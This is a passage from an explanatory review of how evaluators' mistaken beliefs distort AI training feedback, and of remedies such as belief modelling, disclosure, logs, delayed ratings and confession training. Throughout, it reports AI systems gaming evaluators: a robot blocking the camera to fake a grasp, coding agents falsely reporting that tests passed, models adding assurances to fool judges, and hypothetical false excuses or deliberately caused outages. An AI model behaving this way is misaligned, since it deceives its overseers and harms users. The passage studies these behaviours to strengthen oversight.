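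People pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response instead, which calls Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

The figure of 91% undetected overstates how confused people were. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the reason matched the response the person had actually chosen, so they seem to have remembered it and perhaps not read the page closely. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it". People clearly defended the content of the swapped response in only 21% of cases. Language models did the initial coding, and Wu checked the classification of the reasons by hand. The page also showed only one response, whereas many labelling tools show both.

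The experiment suggests that a developer who asks for reasons afterwards will sometimes get reasons invented on the spot. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because these people had made their choices before the swap. A question about a belief, such as "Is the robot holding the ball?", may be more reliable than a question about why someone preferred a clip, though Wu didn't test this. Asking early probably also helps. Gong and Zhang asked about spilled coffee before anyone had rated a clip, so their participants had no ratings to justify.

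Language models that stand in for human evaluators have a similar weakness. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Some of the models that resisted were relying on their own written reasons. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

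Wu also swapped some of the preferences in a public dataset before training reward models on it, to measure how much damage wrong labels do. For the smaller of two models, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap in reward between better and worse responses shrank much faster. In the smaller model it halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger model when 33% were. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Mistaken beliefs may well do most of their damage on such close calls, because a slight misconception is enough to change the label, and a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss that damage.

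### Whether a model of beliefs would help an AI exploit them

One argument against belief modelling is that an AI system that can predict what evaluators believe could mislead them, producing the false reports that developers want to prevent. For example, if the system predicts that people will think the hand is holding the ball whenever the hand blocks the camera's view, it can place the hand between the camera and the ball.

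The reply is that the effect depends on what the model of beliefs is for. The developer can use it to interpret feedback, or the AI can use it to choose actions that will win good feedback. With a robot that succeeds in 70% of its attempts to grasp the ball, the same estimate of the evaluators' beliefs gives two very different targets:

| Behaviour | Score that evaluators would give | Value inferred from their feedback |
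|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp the ball | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 |
| Holds its hand in front of the ball | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot trained to maximise the first column learns to block the view, and one trained to maximise the second learns to grasp the ball. Standard training already uses the first column, without any explicit model of beliefs. The therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues learned to identify easily misled users from clues as slight as a favourite colour, without being given a model of those users. Refusing to model evaluators' beliefs would therefore not have protected these users.

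The reply is good, but developers have to keep the two uses apart. A model of beliefs that only adjusts rewards within the training software is fairly easy to confine. Separating the uses is harder in a language model that talks to users, because the ability that helps it understand a confused question also helps it guess which false answer the user would accept. How it uses that ability then depends on whether its training rewards the user's approval or an estimate of what the user would want if they knew the facts.

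Even if the developer uses the model of evaluators' beliefs only to interpret feedback, the model can become outdated as the system changes. Suppose the robot finds a new position that looks like a grasp to evaluators, and the model doesn't account for this mistake. In the next round of feedback, evaluators will score that position as a grasp, and the correction won't fix their scores. To catch this, the developer needs an occasional check that doesn't depend on what evaluators see, such as a reading from a sensor in the robot's palm.

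Some uses of an inferred belief fall between interpretation and exploitation. Gong and Zhang mention that a robot could act as people expect whenever feasible, even if another action would be slightly better. This can make sense for a robot arm working next to someone who needs to predict where it will move. For the vacuum, it would mean driving onto the hardwood because the owner expects it to. The simplest use Gong and Zhang suggest is telling the person that their belief is mistaken.

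## Telling evaluators what the AI can do and what it did

Disclosure means giving evaluators accurate information about what a system can do or has done. If someone tells the vacuum's owner that it gets stuck on hardwood nine times out of ten, the owner can see that driving into the living room is worth −2.6 points instead of 1, and gives the vacuum a good rating for staying out. Disclosure is simpler than belief modelling because the learning algorithm needs no change and the developer doesn't have to guess what each owner believed. But the evaluator has to understand the information and believe it, and somebody has to make sure that it is true.

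### Before the evaluator judges

Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers tell labellers about known limits, such as gaps in the training data or a vehicle that can't turn as tightly as most. They also recommend alternating between collecting feedback and training, and showing labellers the current policy's behaviour before each new round. Their driving study suggests that even a short video can change some people's preferences.

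An unrepresentative demonstration can mislead people. For example, the delivery robot climbs steps cleanly 40% of the time, and the steps are the better choice only if it succeeds more than half the time. An evaluator who watches ten randomly chosen attempts has about a one in six chance of seeing six or more clean climbs and wrongly preferring the steps. With 50 attempts, the chance of seeing a majority of clean climbs falls to about 6%. If the developer has a record of thousands of attempts, telling evaluators the success rate would be quicker than showing them attempts. Early in training, the developer should probably also give them a forecast of how good the robot will become.

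Evaluators may also need to know how the system works. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) tested ways of explaining a robot that learns the names of objects. The robot recognises objects only by printed markers, understands only fixed phrases and requires its teacher to do things in a set order. In one of the study's videos, it gives up because its teacher says "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". Someone who doesn't know about the fixed phrases could easily think the camera was at fault.

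The researchers randomly assigned people to see an instruction video about the robot's components, a live display of its internal state, both or neither. They analysed answers from 122 people. Those who saw both named about 0.8 more of the robot's four relevant hardware parts than those who saw neither (p = 0.021). The two groups that watched the video mentioned the microphone much more often than the others, but mentions of the speaker, which the video left out, did not differ significantly. People seem to have learned particular facts without becoming more observant in general. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many of the robot's abilities they named (p = 0.084), and nobody in the study taught the robot anything.

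In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Todd Kulesza and colleagues looked more directly at whether understanding a system improves people's corrections. They had 62 people adjust a music recommender over several days, after giving some of them a tutorial on how it chose songs. The people whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. Understanding may have helped them, or people who tried harder may have both learned more and made better corrections.

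In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* (2015), 77 people corrected a program that sorted messages by topic. One group could see why the program had sorted each message and could change the weight it gave to particular words. The other group could only relabel messages. The group with explanations understood the program 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Since this group also had a more powerful way to make corrections, the explanations may account for only part of the difference.

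### Teaching people how to judge

Developers can also train evaluators to judge in the way the learning algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a delivery-van game like the one in Knox and colleagues' earlier study. They taught some people to calculate the partial return of a short drive (the total reward earned during it) and others to calculate its regret (how far it fell short of the best possible driving). Everyone in both groups saw a worked example and practised with feedback before comparing 50 pairs of drives.

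Each group's choices fitted the formula it had learned better than an untrained group's choices did (p < 0.01). An algorithm that learned from the people trained in regret found near-optimal driving more often than one that learned from untrained people. Training in partial return led to comparatively poor driving, even though people followed that formula more closely. Getting people to follow the algorithm's formula is therefore not enough if the formula leaves out something important.

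Some people also had trouble applying their training to a new task. In another experiment, people trained on the van game and then judged a spaceship's flight in a game with different rewards. Those who had learned partial return still used it, but those who had learned regret did no better than untrained people. They reported more difficulty focusing, and the researchers suspect that learning a demanding method and then a new game had tired them out. A simpler approach, changing only the wording of the question, had significant effects for some formulas and settings but not others.

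This kind of training teaches evaluators how to judge but doesn't correct their false beliefs. An evaluator who thinks the delivery robot succeeds 80% of the time can calculate correctly and still prefer the steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem by first teaching everyone the rewards and how the vehicle moves.

### Choosing which facts to tell

A modern AI system has far more limits than people would want to read about. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) points out that people don't want to spend long training a robot, and proposes explaining only the parts they misunderstand. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats choosing what to explain as a search problem.

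The robot has a plan that is the cheapest one according to its own model of the world. The person's model differs in several places, so another plan looks cheaper to them. Each possible correction changes one item in the person's model to match the robot's. A set of corrections is a *complete* explanation if

cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan

when we calculate both costs in the corrected model. The researchers look for the smallest complete explanation, because longer ones are harder to take in.

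Their example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the body automatically. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives across the room and puts the block down. The person doesn't know about these requirements, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Telling them only that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

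Telling the person only that driving requires a lowered body, which is also true, would make things worse, because they would think that Fetch had skipped this step and that its plan couldn't work. The same confusion can arise if they learn this after the short explanation. Fetch could prevent it by also explaining that tucking the arm lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it.

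The vacuum's owner might falsely believe that it grips hardwood, empties its own bin and navigates with a camera instead of a laser. After correcting the beliefs about the bin or the camera, the owner still values driving into the living room at 1 point. Correcting the belief about hardwood lowers that value to −2.6, so this correction is the smallest explanation for skipping the room.

The wording has to be strong enough to convince the owner that driving in isn't worth the risk. If the owner thinks the vacuum gets stuck with probability q, driving in is worth (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q points, which is positive whenever q is below 25%. An owner who reads "sometimes gets stuck on hardwood" and takes that to mean one time in five will still value driving in at 0.2 points and give the vacuum a low rating for staying out.

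Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already knows the person's model, which brings back part of the difficulty of belief modelling. Asking the owner a few questions might be enough for a vacuum, but not for a complicated system. Several explanations can also be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people don't value them equally.

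The method also starts with a plan that is already the best one, which is a more serious problem for training because developers collect feedback partly to find out whether the system's behaviour is good. Suppose the vacuum has a slow mode in which it gets stuck on hardwood only 5% of the time. Using this mode in the living room would be worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 points, so skipping the room was a mistake. But an owner who hears only about the 90% risk at normal speed will approve of skipping it. A better method for feedback would look for the smallest set of facts, here including the slow mode, that leads the owner to rank all the options as a fully informed owner would.

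### Questions that show what a robot has learned

Robots also give people information through the questions they ask. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. If it asks the user to choose between a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high one that doesn't, the robot learns a lot about height from the answer. But the user is likely to conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack them.

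If the robot showed two movements that both stack the dishes at almost the same height, it would make clear what it has learned but would learn very little from the person's answer. Habibian and colleagues therefore designed a method that balances these two aims. With this method, the robot might show one movement that stays low throughout and another that starts high, with both ending in a neat stack.

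In simulations and user studies, robots using this method learned as fast as robots that chose questions only to gather information, and people better understood what the robots had learned. People learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen only to gather information than from random questions. This form of disclosure takes no extra time, because the evaluator has to answer questions anyway.

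### Logs and the AI's own account

Evaluators who judge finished work need to know what the AI did. Reading a full log is slow, so many people rely on the AI's summary. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such summaries leave out. They wrote 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 programming tasks, such as which attempts failed and what risks remained. They had a language model answer these questions from different records.

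| What the reader could see | Score on the questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them directly, so they had the information but hadn't put it in their reports. An evaluator who doesn't know about a problem is unlikely to ask about it. Even on 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the final program worked, readers scored about 35 points lower with the reports than with the full record. Since the readers were language models, people might do worse with the terminal output, which was about four times as long as the reports.

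Making reports slightly more thorough may not help. Xu and colleagues found no benefit from merely mentioning something that a report had described too vaguely, but adding the relevant evidence raised scores by 19 points compared with the mention alone.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 real programming sessions. The typical agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its final report, and on average the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Omissions are expected in a summary, but when agents departed from their original plans, their reports also tended to resemble the plan more than the work. In one session, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Evaluators who rely on the report may therefore be most mistaken about how an agent worked when it departed from its plan.

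Some of the reports coding agents give on their own work are wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 programming sessions in which about 23% of misalignment episodes were inaccurate self-reports.

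Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators who believe such reports may reward the report instead of the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that learned to predict the output of software tools. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

The log and the report can work well together if software compares them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the log. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could flag any claimed result that no action in the log verified. The evaluator could then read a short report and still see, for example, that the AI never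 ran the tests.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some mistaken beliefs disappear once people see what happened. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely claims that one has it. The claim gets as high a rating as a true one if the customer rates the chat before buying, but a low rating if they rate it after finding out it was false.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this difference. The researchers argue that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, which the assistant can change by exaggerating, while a later rating depends on the outcome, which the assistant's words can't change once the customer has chosen. They used a language model to simulate customers and the outcomes of their decisions, because exposing real people to bad purchases would be costly and ethically difficult.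 When they trained an assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the average benefit to customers fell below zero.

They then had 200 people use one of two trained assistants. The researchers scored the benefit of each decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement, and up to 1 for buying one that did, depending on its price.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
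|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no sign that one assistant was misleading customers. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, although the feedback used in training came from simulated customers. The benefit of later ratings also extended beyond shopping: on tests of whether models invent facts, the model trained on later ratings scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

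People who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. An assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase could therefore still get a high rating, much like Williams and colleagues' booking assistant that talked users out of their trips. Errors in the simulated outcomes can also do harm. If the simulator wrongly treats a television as having 8K, the assistant has no reason to exaggerate but may still learn to recommend that television.

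People can also know the outcome without knowing what caused it. The customer who paid too much for a kettle knew the correct price by the time they rated the chat, but didn't know that the search tool had found an old page. They needed a log to avoid blaming the language model.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make models' accounts of what they did more reliable by training them to confess. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed and report whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. OpenAI researchers quoted in Willison (2026) compare this to an "anonymous tip line" because the model earns a reward for reporting its own misbehavior and keeps any reward the misbehavior earned.

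In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model got the lengths wrong but wrote "12" or "18" after each sentence. A busy evaluator might well have believed these labels. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that it hid depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its violations.

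OpenAI also trained a model with a weak, easily fooled judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that can convince a judge. This may not hold when the judge can't check the evidence. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. Most of the missed violations happened because the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model can't confess to using old prices, for example, if it doesn't know that its search tool returned last year's page.

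*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related method that puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights. These weights are off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter can't change how the model answers. OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both answering and reporting, which could in theory make the answers worse.

Developers have to be careful about showing a model's confessions to evaluators. If an evaluator gives an answer a lower rating because of a confession, training may teach the model to confess less. It is safer to use confessions to find out how often something goes wrong, and to score individual answers from independent records.

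### When the AI can make excuses

The earlier search tool example shows why the source of evaluators' information matters. The tool works half the time, and when it works, it leads to a right answer 90% of the time. Telling evaluators about the outages raises the average score for searching from −0.10 to 0.40, so the AI learns to search instead of guessing.

Suppose the evaluators learn about outages only from the AI. The AI can then blame any wrong answer on a failed search tool. Evaluators who believe this will score the answer 0, while an evaluator who knew the tool had worked would score it −1.

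Honest account: 0.40

False excuses: 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

False excuses raise the AI's feedback by 0.05 points per request without improving its answers. They also weaken the reward for accuracy. If the AI read search results carelessly and was right only 60% of the time, it would average 0.10 points with honest accounts and 0.30 with false excuses. Careful reading would add 0.30 points to the average with honest accounts but only 0.15 with false excuses.

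Occasional checks may not remove the incentive to make false excuses. If a developer catches half of them and scores those answers −1, an excuse still loses only 0.5 points on average, compared with 1 point for admitting the mistake. A caught excuse would have to score below −2 for admitting the mistake to score higher on average. A complete record from the search tool would work better, because it would expose every false claim of an outage.

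AI agents sometimes give false accounts of their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites documented incidents in which agents claimed to have taken actions they hadn't. So information about faults should come from software that the AI can't edit. Even then, the AI might cause an outage on purpose. For example, if it expects to answer wrongly, it might send a request that it knows will time out. The developer can look for this by checking whether other searches failed at the same time and by repeating the request later.

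### What disclosure can cost

People may follow the information they receive instead of using their own judgment. In another of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the screen displayed either the partial return or the regret of each drive. The researchers didn't tell participants to use these numbers, but participants' choices shifted towards the drives that did better on whichever measure they saw. These numbers were correct, but if a developer displayed an AI's estimate of its own performance, evaluators might repeat the estimate in their feedback, including its mistakes.

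A developer can reduce this risk by giving evaluators facts, such as "the search returned an error", and leaving out any overall score. Evaluators could also record a first judgment before they see the AI's account. Some people may be reluctant to change that judgment, so the developer could instead withhold the account from a random group and compare their feedback with everyone else's.

Disclosure can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found basic logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Developers can test for this by planting known errors in some of the work and counting how many evaluators notice. They can also stop the AI from praising its own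 work. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant, trained with a method called SALMON, that began claiming its answers were helpful or perfect, so its developers added a rule against the assistant judging its own performance.

Some evaluators won't be able to use the information. Dandekar and colleagues warn that labellers may need technical knowledge to understand a system's limits, and the people who learned to calculate regret struggled even with a simple game. To check whether an explanation has worked, the developer could ask a short question, such as how many of the delivery robot's next ten climbs will succeed. Any answer below five is accurate enough to choose between the steps and the ramp. If someone answers eight, the developer should explain again before dropping that person's feedback, because keeping only the people who understood the first time could leave an unrepresentative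 group.

People may also dislike an AI that blames others. In a 2010 experiment by Victoria Groom and colleagues, people taught a robot their preferences, and the robot performed badly. It then blamed the person, the team or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself. People might not mind an AI blaming a search tool, but if they do, training on their ratings could teach the AI to apologise for outages it didn't cause. That would mislead evaluators and developers about what needs fixing.

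The product's interface can report the fault instead, with a neutral notice such as "Search was unavailable from 14:02 to 14:10". The AI then doesn't have to choose between blaming the tool and taking the blame itself, and evaluators don't have to rely on the AI's account.
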